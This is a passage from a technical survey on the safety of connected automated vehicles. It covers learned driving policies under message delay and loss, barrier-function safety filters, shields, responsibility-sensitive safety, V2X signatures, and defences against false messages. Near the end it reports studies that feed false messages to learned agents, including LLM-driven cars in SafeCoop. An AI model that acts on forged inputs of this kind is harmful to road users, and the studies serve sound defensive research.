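Fan and colleagues then tested the policy with delayed and lost messages, without retraining it. When status records arrived 30 to 180 ms late, or 10% to 50% of them were lost, completion and collision rates hardly changed, but mean crossing time rose by one to two standard deviations of its normal variation between episodes. They also applied the same ranges of delay and loss to intention messages, with status records 60 ms late and 3% lost. Completion rate, collision rate and mean crossing time each changed by no more than about a third of a standard deviation.

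When crashes are rare, a change that is small in standard deviations can be a large relative change in the collision rate. If the four vehicles in the main test collided as two pairs in separate episodes, one standard deviation is about 0.46 percentage points. An increase of a fifth of that would nearly double the collision rate, and a test with so few crashes could easily miss it.

The simulator's timing also makes delay less harmful. Within each 100 ms step, all cars choose, exchange requests and arbitrate, so a request without delay arrives before anyone needs it. The simulator rounds short delays at random, so 70% of requests with a 30 ms delay also arrive immediately. On LTE-V2X, where the average slot wait is about 50 ms, cars would have to pause before arbitrating or use older requests.

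Stop/Go actions also hide small errors, because a slightly wrong record has no effect unless it changes the decision. A mistaken Stop that lasts one step causes brief, light braking, and a mistaken Go does no harm while the car can still stop. At 50 km/h with hard braking, the car can still stop until it is about 12 metres from the line, so it can reverse roughly the first 30 of its 40 decisions. A policy that sets acceleration directly, as in a platoon, would pass each error on to the engine or brakes.

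The losses were also independent, which favours a system that repeats its messages so often. Even at 50% loss, 97% of new requests get through within half a second. But two LTE-V2X cars that reserve the same slot lose contact with each other for about 2.5 seconds, more than half of the four-second approach. They can't compare new requests during that time, so the test without intention messages is probably a better guide to the danger than the test with 50% loss. The gap would also block status messages, and no test heavily degraded both types at once. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled communication only at the 0.1-second step, and they plan tests with recorded V2X data.

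### Drivers who change their minds

The trained policy still performed well when the road, the amount of traffic, the share of CAVs or the mix of drivers changed on its own. In all of these tests, every vehicle crossed and at most 0.36% were in collisions.

Collisions involved 8.42% of vehicles when Fan and colleagues combined heavy traffic, 70% aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres, compared with 0.10% in heavy traffic alone. Every 12 to 22 seconds in the combined test, one human driver accelerated sharply, braked hard, forced a lane change, rushed after the car in front, or started and then braked.

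Every vehicle still crossed, and the mean crossing time was 43.07 seconds, slightly shorter than the 44.70 seconds in heavy traffic alone. The CAVs apparently did not become more cautious as the drivers became less predictable. Better radio links would not have solved this, because the drivers announced nothing and acted after the CAVs had made their predictions. A car that has already entered the junction can no longer use Stop, so its safety depends on a check that acts on its acceleration.

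## Safety filters between the learned policy and the brakes

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that could break a safety condition. It runs at every control step, usually ten or more times a second, and acts on the acceleration and steering commands, so it can brake a car that has already entered a junction.

### What a collision penalty leaves open

A policy trained with a collision penalty can still take small risks to save time, and the penalty lowers risk only on average and only in the traffic that the simulator produces. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained policies on simulated copies of a roundabout and an unsignalised junction in Aachen. The reward penalised collisions, short times to collision and driving close to the lane edge, but the policies still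 had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 1.27 on the other, counting contact with lane boundaries. A more far-sighted safety reward cut the rate to 0.05 on the familiar map but only to 0.59 on the unfamiliar one.

A filter works whether or not the policy has encountered a situation before, but it needs a model of how vehicles move and good data about nearby vehicles.

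### From a barrier function to an acceleration limit

A control barrier function (CBF), written $h$, is non-negative in safe states. In the form that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed, the controller has to limit how fast $h$ falls:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

With a constant decay rate $\alpha$, the condition $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$ keeps $h$ positive for any car that starts with a positive $h$. The derivative of $e^{\alpha t}h$ is $e^{\alpha t}(\dot h + \alpha h)$, which the condition keeps at zero or above, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. Some earlier methods did not let $h$ fall at all, which would stop a car from getting closer to the vehicle ahead even from 200 metres away.

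For car following, a simple choice is a standstill distance of 5 metres plus one second of travel at the car's own speed:

$$h = g - 5 - v$$

Here $g$ is the gap in metres and $v$ the follower's speed in m/s. The gap changes at the rate $v_L - v$, where $v_L$ is the leader's speed, and $v$ changes at the rate $a$, the follower's acceleration. So $\dot h = v_L - v - a$, and with a decay rate of 0.5 per second the condition becomes

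$$a \le (v_L - v) + 0.5\,(g - 5 - v)$$

With a gap of 30 metres and both cars at 20 m/s, $h$ is 5 metres and the follower may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s².

The filter then looks for the permitted acceleration closest to the policy's proposal $a_\pi$:

$$\min_a\ (a - a_\pi)^2 \quad \text{subject to the limit above and } a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max}$$

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation with a squared cost and linear constraints. In the example, the filter reduces a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² to 2.5 and leaves a proposal of 1 m/s², or braking, unchanged. This case doesn't need a QP, but a QP also handles a car that steers and has several neighbours. Ames and colleagues added comfort and speed goals to the same program as soft constraints, so that an adaptive cruise controller drops below its set speed when necessary to keep its distance.

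### What older data cost

A follower with a clear view measures the gap and the leader's speed by radar. A car on a slip road, about to merge behind a vehicle that a noise barrier hides, has only messages. Suppose the last message gave the leader's speed as 20 m/s, and the follower extrapolates from it to a gap of 30 metres. If the leader may have been braking at 8 m/s² for the $\tau$ seconds since then, it may be $8\tau$ slower than reported and $4\tau^2$ metres closer. The safe limit falls to

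$$a \le 2.5 - 8\tau - 2\tau^2$$

| Age of the data | Limit at a 30 m gap | Gap needed to hold 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2.5 m/s² | 25.0 m |
| 120 ms | 1.5 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 200 ms | 0.8 m/s² | 28.4 m |
| 420 ms | −1.2 m/s² | 32.4 m |
| 840 ms | −5.6 m/s² | 41.3 m |
| 2,500 ms | beyond any brakes | 90.0 m |

After three lost messages in a row, the follower's data are 420 ms old and it has to brake even if the leader has done nothing. The acceleration limit reaches zero when the data are about 290 ms old. With a gap of 32.4 metres instead of the original 30, the follower could get through the three losses without braking. A filter that treated the old data as current would allow 2.5 m/s² of acceleration when the follower may need to brake.

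Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, found that a learned safe controller for a group of robots became much less safe when its training ignored delay. They gave each robot a predictor that estimates its neighbours' current positions from the last data received and the age of that data. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) reports that prediction inside the safety filter let a robot swarm tolerate update periods 1.4 to 2.3 times longer. In one noise setting, a constant-velocity estimate did as well as a learned predictor.

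In the same study, a constant wider margin made a bottleneck less safe, probably because the robots could not all keep that margin in the narrow passage. Merging cars could have the same problem. Margins that ignore speed data also become very large on the road. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) adds $2v_{\max}\tau$ to the minimum distance, which is 0.84 metres for its robots at 1 m/s and 420 ms. For cars at 20 m/s it would be 16.8 metres, while extrapolation leaves a position error of 0.7 metres. The paper does have a sound reason for using a fixed distance. In its junction example, network problems made a time-varying required distance jump, which immediately pushed $h$ below zero and left the filter without a solution.

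### RSR-RSMARL: a filter on one-tenth-scale cars

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy with a CBF filter on physical one-tenth-scale cars. They call the system RSR-RSMARL. "RSR" stands for real-sim-real, because they designed the training around the limits of the hardware, trained the policy in the simulator CARLA, and ran it on the cars without further training. They published the paper in June 2025 and later revised it, and some results differ between versions.

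On the vehicles, messages took 10 to 20 ms over Wi-Fi, and each car sent five a second. Just before the next message arrived, the newest data were therefore usually 210 to 220 ms old, and 200 ms of that came from the sending interval. The policy and the filter ran ten times a second, so each message was used for about two decisions.

Each decision works as follows:

1. The policy receives the car's own observations and the delayed data from its neighbours. Its possible actions are to keep lane and speed, change lane to either side, accelerate or brake by set amounts, or make an emergency stop.
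2. A conventional controller turns an action into a reference command.
3. The filter looks for a command close to this reference that satisfies a CBF condition with $h = x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{own}} - c\,v - \Delta$. If the QP has a solution, the action counts as safe.
4. The car takes one of the safe actions. If there are none, it makes an emergency stop.

The worked case uses this $h$ with $c = 1$ second and $\Delta = 5$ metres. Smith and colleagues trained the policy with a variant of MAPPO that adds a critic for the worst outcome that input errors could cause. An earlier version of the paper used a fixed delay of one step in training. The revised version uses delays of 0 to 5 steps but doesn't state how long a step lasts. If a step lasts 100 ms, the same as the decision interval, the delays reach 500 ms, well above the measured age. If a step lasts 50 ms, they reach only 250 ms.

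The hardware tests used a miniature three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. The earlier version gives these collisions and completion times.

| Version | Highway, no obstacles | Highway, 1 | Highway, 2 | Oval, no obstacles | Oval, 1 | Oval, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and V2V | 0 (34.2 s) | 0 (35.4 s) | 0 (36.1 s) | 0 (47.6 s) | 0 (48.9 s) | 0 (49.7 s) |
| V2V, no filter | 1 (31.8 s) | 2 (32.5 s) | 3 (33.0 s) | 1 (41.3 s) | 2 (42.5 s) | 3 (43.1 s) |
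| Filter, no V2V | 0 (36.7 s) | 1 (37.9 s) | 1 (38.5 s) | 0 (54.8 s) | 1 (56.2 s) | 1 (57.1 s) |

The filter made the cars 8% to 15% slower and removed all 12 collisions. Without messages, the filtered cars were slower still and collided four times. The table does not give the number of runs behind each entry, so the pattern is more informative than any single number. The low speed also limits how far the result applies to roads. The target speed in the simulator was 3.6 km/h, at which a car covers 22 centimetres in 220 ms, compared with 6.6 metres at 108 km/h.

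In simulation with a delay of two steps, the revised version reports 42 collisions without the filter and 2 with it. The earlier version reports 42 and 0. It also reports 28 collisions for a filtered variant that the text treats as having no communication.

It is unclear whether these figures are totals or averages over 50 test episodes. The earlier version describes them both ways, and the revised version calls them averages. They are more plausibly totals, because an average of 42 would mean three cars colliding about once every ten steps of a 400-step episode. If so, the filter reduced collisions from 0.84 to 0.04 per episode, a large effect, although 50 episodes are too few to measure how often rare crashes happen.

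V2V also reduced the filter's interventions from 18.7% to 11.4% of decisions, presumably because a policy with more information about neighbouring vehicles proposes fewer unsafe actions.

Larger safety margins shrink the safe set, although the revised paper describes them as enlarging it. In the worked case, raising $\Delta$ from 5 to 7 metres lowers $h$ from 5 to 3 metres and the acceleration limit from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, every gap between 25 and 27 metres changes from safe to unsafe. The larger margin is useful when data are old, but it permits fewer actions and so makes emergency stops more likely.

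### When the program has no solution

A headway formula can classify a state as safe even when the brakes cannot keep it safe. Suppose a car at 30 m/s learns by radio of a stationary vehicle beyond a crest. With the same $h$, the limit is $a \le -30 + 0.5\,(g - 35)$. If the warning arrives when the gap exceeds 95 metres, the filter brakes progressively and needs at most 7.5 m/s², just within the 8 m/s² available. If it arrives later, at 75 metres, the filter requires 10 m/s² of braking and the QP has no solution, although full braking would stop the car in 56 metres.

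*Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* relies on the definition of a CBF to show that its QP has a solution.

The filter in this 2025 paper uses ordinary status messages sent ten times a second. The paper's argument holds only if the chosen function meets that definition within the limits of the brakes. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for checking this in advance, but only for linear models.

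Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee trace the problem to the short view of the usual condition, which looks only a step or so ahead. Their filter, BH-CBF, looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped:

1. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step.
2. For each nearby car, it predicts what would happen if both braked fully to a standstill along their routes, and finds the smallest clearance $B$ on the way.
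3. It accepts an action only if full braking from the next step onwards would still leave a clearance of at least $(1-\lambda)B$, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate per step.
4. The two cars divide the permitted loss of clearance between them, and the car that is closing in gets the larger share.

Braking now always passes this test, so the filter always has a solution. Xu and colleagues evaluated the filter on ten deliberately unsafe policies, in 60 one-minute runs on familiar and unfamiliar maps.

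| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition, same vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Full braking whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
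| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter's quadratic program had no solution. Further training with BH-CBF switched on and a small penalty for each intervention also made the policies safer without the filter, reducing collisions from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. No collisions occurred during this training.

At the roundabout, the filtered cars had a median travel time of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 seconds for 1,264 recorded human drivers. They had no collisions, but their ride was much jerkier. They were likely to enter ahead of a circulating car if it was at least 1.39 seconds away, whereas people waited for a gap of 3.89 seconds. Such small gaps depend on the assumption that every vehicle is a CAV and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. Data 420 ms old would lag by almost a third of the 1.39-second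 gap.

### Bounds that the guarantee needs

A filter that allows for old data needs a limit on how old the data can be. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (Rodrigues da Silva and Lin, 2016) formally verifies a cruise controller under varying delay and packet loss, assuming the delay has a known upper bound. Real links don't guarantee such a bound. In simulations for *Mode 0* (2026), the longest gap in a vehicle's safety information averaged about 841 ms under standard sidelink scheduling at critical load. If losses are random, the designer can guarantee only a minimum probability of staying safe, as in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025).

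The guarantee also holds only if other vehicles brake no harder than the filter assumes. If the filter in the worked case assumed at most 6 m/s² and the leader braked at 9 m/s², then with data 420 ms old it would command braking of only 0.3 m/s² when 1.7 m/s² was needed. Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, also found a critical lag in the car's own response, above which no setting of their cruise controller is safe.

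Filters on different cars can also block each other. Two cars side by side at a merge might each treat the other as the vehicle to follow and slow down to open a gap until both stop. Neither has broken a safety condition, so the filters do not make either car move. A priority rule or a grant has to set the order, and the filters then guard against mistakes in carrying it out.

BH-CBF avoids incompatible demands because both cars calculate their shares from the same broadcasts. If one of them misses a broadcast, the shares may no longer add up to one, and the proof does not apply. A central filter would not have this problem if it received every message, but in the tests its computing time exceeded the 100 ms step with 20 or more vehicles. The decentralised filter took 8 ms on average with 50 vehicles.

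### Shields and responsibility-sensitive safety

A logic-based shield starts from a rule, such as "two cars never occupy the crossing at once", written in a formal language called temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that turns such a rule and a simplified model of the surroundings into a program that blocks unsafe actions, whatever the learner does. The main drawback is having to build the model. In the paper's experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones.

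In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) extended shields to handle late data. They treat driving as a game in which the other car makes the worst possible moves and the shield sees them a fixed number of steps late. The shield permits an action only if the car can still avoid every crash afterwards. In CARLA simulations of two cars approaching an uncontrolled junction, the shielded car avoided a collision in every case they tried. With longer delays it braked earlier, and it often released the brakes when the worst case did not happen.

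Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one 0.5-second step and 167 seconds for three steps. The shield is computed before driving, so this doesn't delay braking, but the growth in computation with longer delays and more cars is a problem. With 51 positions and 21 speeds per car, two cars have about 1.1 million combined states, and a third car would multiply that by 1,071. A CBF filter adds only one constraint for each additional neighbour.

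Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the company Mobileye, turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. A car that follows it may still be hit, but should never cause a crash. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The minimum distance to a car ahead is

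$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, $b_r$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_f$ is the hardest the front car may brake. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to brake at $b_r$ or more once the response time is over.

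With both cars at 20 m/s, $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 4$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s², the distance is 40 metres. If the rear car knows the front car only from data that are 420 ms old, the age adds to its response time and the distance grows to 54 metres. If the rear car promises to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the original distance falls to 22 metres. The choice of parameters therefore matters more here than the age of the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because cautious values block traffic and the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the rule for driving in a line.

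RSS also avoids some conflicts between constraints. Each car works out its response to every other car separately and applies the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require the front car to speed up for a car approaching from behind. If they did, a car between a braking leader and a fast follower could be required to brake and speed up at the same time.

| Method | Allowance for old data | Main weakness |
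|---|---|---|
| CBF filter | Prediction or a worst case inside $h$ | The QP may have no solution |
| Logic-based shield | A fixed worst-case delay in the game | The number of states multiplies with each vehicle |
| RSS | A longer response time | Depends on agreed values for braking |

### When messages stop

The worst-case limit for old data already works as a gradual fallback, because the required gap grows with every missing message. This is smoother than a timer that switches the car to another mode. At ten messages a second with independent losses of 10%, a timer that tripped after three consecutive losses would switch modes on one link about every two minutes. After a long enough silence, however, a following car is better off ignoring the radio data and relying on its own sensors.

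The controller in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) falls back in stages. A follower normally uses messages from two vehicles ahead. If one sender fails, it uses the other, and if both fail, it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control with on-board sensors. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) proposes a separate lidar controller that always runs alongside the main one. Detecting the failure is as important as having a spare controller. In a simulation for *An Extendable Maneuver Management Framework with Fault-Tolerant Mechanism* (2022), a vehicle's V2V device failed and all its data turned to zero. A controller without a fallback would process those zeros as real values.

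The gaps must also widen, which takes time. In Ma and colleagues' example, losing the messages raises the minimum headway from 0.67 seconds to 1 second. At 25 m/s, each gap has to grow by about 8 metres, so the last vehicle in a platoon of six has to drop back about 42 metres. If no vehicle drives more than 2 m/s slower than the leader, this takes about 21 seconds, during which a speed disturbance can grow as it passes back along the platoon.

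At the junction with the lorry, the car's own sensors can't replace radio messages, because the car can't detect the other one until it is 15 metres from the line. If it has lost radio contact, it must reach that point at no more than about 32 km/h to be able to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and gentle braking at 3 m/s². A car approaching at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to slow to that speed at the same braking rate, so if the messages stop when it is 55 metres from the line, it can wait about 1.5 seconds for the next one before it has to brake.

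## False, forged and corrupted messages

A car can detect a loss of radio contact and slow down. A false message is harder to deal with, because it arrives on time and in the right format, and the safety filter treats it as true. In the earlier merging example, the filter allowed an acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s². If the hidden vehicle reported 25 m/s while driving at 20 m/s, the limit would rise to 7.5 m/s², more than most cars can manage.

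An outsider with a radio may forge a message or alter a genuine one. A genuine vehicle may send false data because of a fault, such as a satellite receiver that misplaces it by a few metres, or because someone in control of the vehicle falsifies the data. Cryptography works well against outsiders but does nothing about false data from genuine vehicles.

### What a signature proves

IEEE 1609.2, the American standard for securing vehicle messages, requires a car to sign every status message. The car computes the signature from the message and a private key. The receiver checks it with the matching public key, which comes from a certificate that an authority issued. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails. According to Abrar and colleagues, the signature also shows that the sender has permission to send this type of message, and the sender cannot later deny having sent it.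 Certificates can be limited to a region and a period. Chen (2026) found in *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* that the European and Chinese standards now use compatible certificate formats but differ in their default cryptography and procedures for issuing certificates.

An outsider could record a message and resend it later or somewhere else with its signature still valid. The signed data include the time and place of origin, so receivers can discard old or distant messages, and the standard provides a service for detecting exact duplicates. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), the remaining risk is a message repeated within the permitted time window.

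A valid signature does not show that the reported speed is right, because a car with a broken sensor or manipulated software can still correctly sign a wrong speed.

### The cost in bytes and milliseconds

Under the American rules, a car attaches its full certificate to every fifth message. The four messages in between contain a digest that identifies the certificate. Abrar and colleagues give the digest's size as 8 bytes.

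| Part of the message | With full certificate | With digest |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and other driving data | 39 bytes | 39 bytes |
| Security header | 28 bytes | 28 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Certificate or digest | 170 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Total | 301 bytes | 139 bytes |

The average message is 171 bytes, and less than a quarter of that describes the driving. Shorter messages save airtime on 802.11p but not on LTE-V2X, where the SAE profile assigns at least two subchannels to any message.

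Signing a message and checking a signature each take about a millisecond or less on dedicated chips. On a real on-board unit, Chen found that messages under the American system took longer to check than European or Chinese ones. By default, American certificates contain only a value from which the receiver must reconstruct the public key.

The delay is much longer when two cars meet for the first time, because a receiver cannot check a message that carries a digest instead of a certificate until it has the certificate itself. If a car comes into range just after sending its certificate, the receiver waits 400 ms from the first message it hears, and a car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in that time. If the radio loses the message with the certificate, the wait grows to 900 ms and the distance to 12.5 metres. European cars send a certificate at least once a second. A receiver can also ask nearby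 vehicles for a missing one, but *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) puts the resulting delay at several hundred milliseconds or more. These delays are a particular problem at a blind corner, where the first messages to get through are the urgent ones.

Leaving certificates out of some messages is an old compromise. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) reports that a platoon doing this had about as many crashes as it did without any security. But vehicles in a platoon stay together and soon have each other's certificates, so this is weak evidence about vehicles meeting for the first time.

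Quantum-resistant signatures would slow first contact between vehicles. With Falcon-512, a message that includes a certificate grows to 1,735 bytes. In Abrar and colleagues' simulation, the radio usually split it into two fragments, and the receiver needed both. If each fragment had an independent 80% chance of arriving, the certificate would get through 64% of the time. With Dilithium-2, another standard signature, a message takes 2,495 bytes even when a digest replaces the certificate, which is 14 bytes more than the LTE-V2X channel can carry in one transmission.

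### Changing identities

Status messages are not encrypted, so if a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could follow it from its owner's home to work. Cars therefore hold a pool of certificates without names, called pseudonyms, and switch between them. In the European system that Chen describes, the authority that issues pseudonyms asks a separate enrolment authority to confirm the car's long-term identity, so both authorities must cooperate to trace a pseudonym back to a car.

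Changing pseudonyms protects privacy but makes it harder to deal with misbehaviour. When a suspicious car changes its pseudonym, its neighbours lose their record of what it did. An honest car that switches during a manoeuvre can briefly appear as two vehicles, until the old entry expires from its neighbours' lists. A car also has several valid pseudonyms at the same time, so a dishonest one might pose as several cars.

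An authority that has identified a misbehaving vehicle can revoke its certificates by publishing a value that lets receivers recognise all of the vehicle's pseudonyms, which nobody could link before. Revocation takes time, so a car at a junction still has to decide for itself whether to trust a message it has just received.

### What false messages did in simulation

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. They ran the same traffic once without false data, once with each of nine families of false data, and once with all nine together. In the runs with attacks, 374 vehicles sent false data, and 150 honest vehicles adjusted their speed to the messages they received.

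False speed and motion reports did the most harm, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without false data. For the other eight families of false data, the count ranged from 60 to 76 and was below 66 in four of them. Differences this small are probably due to chance, since the study used one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds. A car was following a command based on a false message in only 17 of the 105 collisions.

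In one of these collisions, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated from almost a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. In another run, a stationary car's false report led car A to move off. A then truthfully reported its own movement, and car B moved off in response. Checking A's message for false content would not have helped B, because the message was true.

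The simulation probably overstates the danger, because Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's usual protection against driving into the car ahead whenever a message-based command was active. A real car would still have radar to detect the car ahead.

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four CAVs in 32 critical scenarios in CARLA and scored their driving, with higher scores for better driving. A large language model drives each car, and the cars tell each other in ordinary language what they see and intend to do.

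| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.51 |
| Driving alone | 34.72 | 55.71% | 1.04 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.55 |
| False content, with defence | 51.27 | 62.53% | 0.49 |
| Lost connections | 39.60 | 58.02% | 1.49 |

False content made cooperation worse than driving alone. Vehicle collisions hardly increased, but the cars completed much less of their routes. The defence uses language models to check whether a message looks suspicious and whether it agrees with the receiver's own view, other cars' messages and earlier messages. It recovered most of the lost score, but CARLA paused until every model had finished, so the time taken by the checks did not affect the driving.

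### Checks against physics and the car's own sensors

Simple checks catch crude errors. A car that reports a speed of 46 m/s should move about 46 metres in the next second. If its reported speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s in 100 ms, the implied acceleration is 50 m/s², which no road car can reach.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two checks on position. The receiver discards a message if the claimed position is beyond radio range, or if

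$$|d_{\text{claimed}} - \hat d| > \tau\,\hat d$$

where $\hat d$ is the distance estimated from the received signal and $\tau$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 30%, a sender that appears to be 60 metres away can claim any distance from 42 to 78 metres. Signal strength is a rough guide to distance, though. If the estimate has a standard error of 15%, this check also rejects about 6% of honest messages. Lowering a sender's trust score after each failure therefore hurt honest vehicles, and the final design only discards the message. The check also doesn't work on forwarded messages, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

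*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a learned detector on VeReMi, a public dataset of false vehicle messages. The cases include random positions and speeds, deliberate delays, and true positions shifted by a constant offset. Random positions contradict one another almost immediately. A constant offset of 3 metres is consistent with the reported speed and every physical limit, but it can put a car in the wrong lane.

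A faulty satellite receiver could produce the same offset. The receiving car has to avoid the error whatever caused it, but an authority needs to know the cause before it revokes a certificate. *IPEK* (2026), a trust system for reports of road events, addresses this problem by testing with honest vehicles that sometimes make mistakes, more often when they are further from the event. Its simulation assumes that every message within range arrives, so it does not show how missing reports affect the system.

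A car can best check a report with its own sensors, but the car behind the lorry must be close to the line before its sensors can detect the hidden car. A roadside unit (RSU) with a view of both roads could confirm the report earlier.

Most physical checks don't work on learned vectors, so researchers have built defences into the policy itself.

### ADMAC: a weight for each message

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, propose a system called ADMAC, which estimates how reliable each message is. Agent $i$ gives every possible action a preference score:

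$$v_i = f_{BP}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{MP}(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i[k] = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_l e^{v_i[l]}}$$

Here $f_{BP}(h_i)$ gives the action scores based on the agent's own memory $h_i$, which includes its latest observation $o_i$, and $f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)$ gives the scores added by message $m_j$. The weight $w_i(m_j)$, between 0 and 1, is the message's estimated reliability. The second formula converts the total scores into the probability $p_i[k]$ of each action $k$.

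Suppose a car's own information gives Go a score of 0.5 and Stop a score of 0, so it chooses Go with 62% probability. A warning about a hidden car adds 3 to Stop. At full weight, the warning lowers the probability of Go to 8%, but at a weight of 0.1 it lowers it only to 55%. A low weight therefore helps against false warnings but is dangerous when the warning is true.

In training, the agents first learn to cooperate without any attacks. The researchers then replace many of the messages with random or deliberately misleading ones. They label a message reliable if it favours the action that the agent would choose without interference, even if the message is false. Finally, a separate network learns to predict these labels from the message and the agent's own memory and observation.

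ADMAC had the best overall performance in three small cooperative games with five agents, including against types of attack it had not been trained on. It did better still with a perfect reliability estimator, so the estimator's mistakes account for the difference. ADMAC works less well when a message contains information that the receiver cannot get elsewhere, as is usual at a blind junction. It also chooses among discrete actions, so it would need changes before it could set a platoon's acceleration.

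Another approach, R-MACRL, tries to repair suspicious messages instead of giving them less weight. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that R-MACRL's win rate dropped to 80.9% in one comparison because its filter altered correct messages.

### AME: voting over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. Its method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains a policy that uses the agent's own observations and a random subset of $k$ messages. In use, the agent runs the policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number such as an acceleration.

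With $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages, of which up to $C$ are corrupted. For the median, the guarantee requires that more than half of the subsets contain no corrupted message:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The chosen acceleration then lies within the range of accelerations computed from clean subsets. With eight messages, two of them corrupted, and $k=2$, 15 of the 28 subsets are clean, just over half, so the median condition holds. In a vote between actions, the winner must also have more votes than the number of subsets with a corrupted message, which is 13 here, so it needs at least 14. The median condition can hold for some $k$ only if fewer than half the senders are corrupted, or $C < (N-1)/2$.

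A car that hears from two others therefore has no protection if either is corrupted. With three others, the guarantee covers one corrupted sender, but only if $k=1$, which means each vote relies on a single message. If each sender independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, the condition would fail about 2% of the time with two senders and 0.03% of the time with three. The risk may be higher with deliberate lies, because several dishonest senders may act together, or one may use several pseudonyms. Packet loss can also break the condition. If one of three senders lies and the radio loses one honest message, half of the remaining messages are false.

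Even when the condition holds, the vote can produce the wrong action. Suppose a car receives messages from three honest vehicles, only one of which can see the hidden car. That vehicle's message produces a vote for Stop, and the other two produce votes for Go. The receiving car goes, which satisfies the guarantee because the votes for Go came from honest messages. AME assumes that honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions, which is often untrue at a blind junction.

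Sun and colleagues tested AME with nine agents collecting food and ten managing inventories, not with cars. The agents earned about the same reward with one or two corrupted senders as with none. Yu, Qiu and colleagues found that AME performed poorly in their own games when there were no attacks, because a consensus discards information that only one sender has.

### Finding the false view in shared perception

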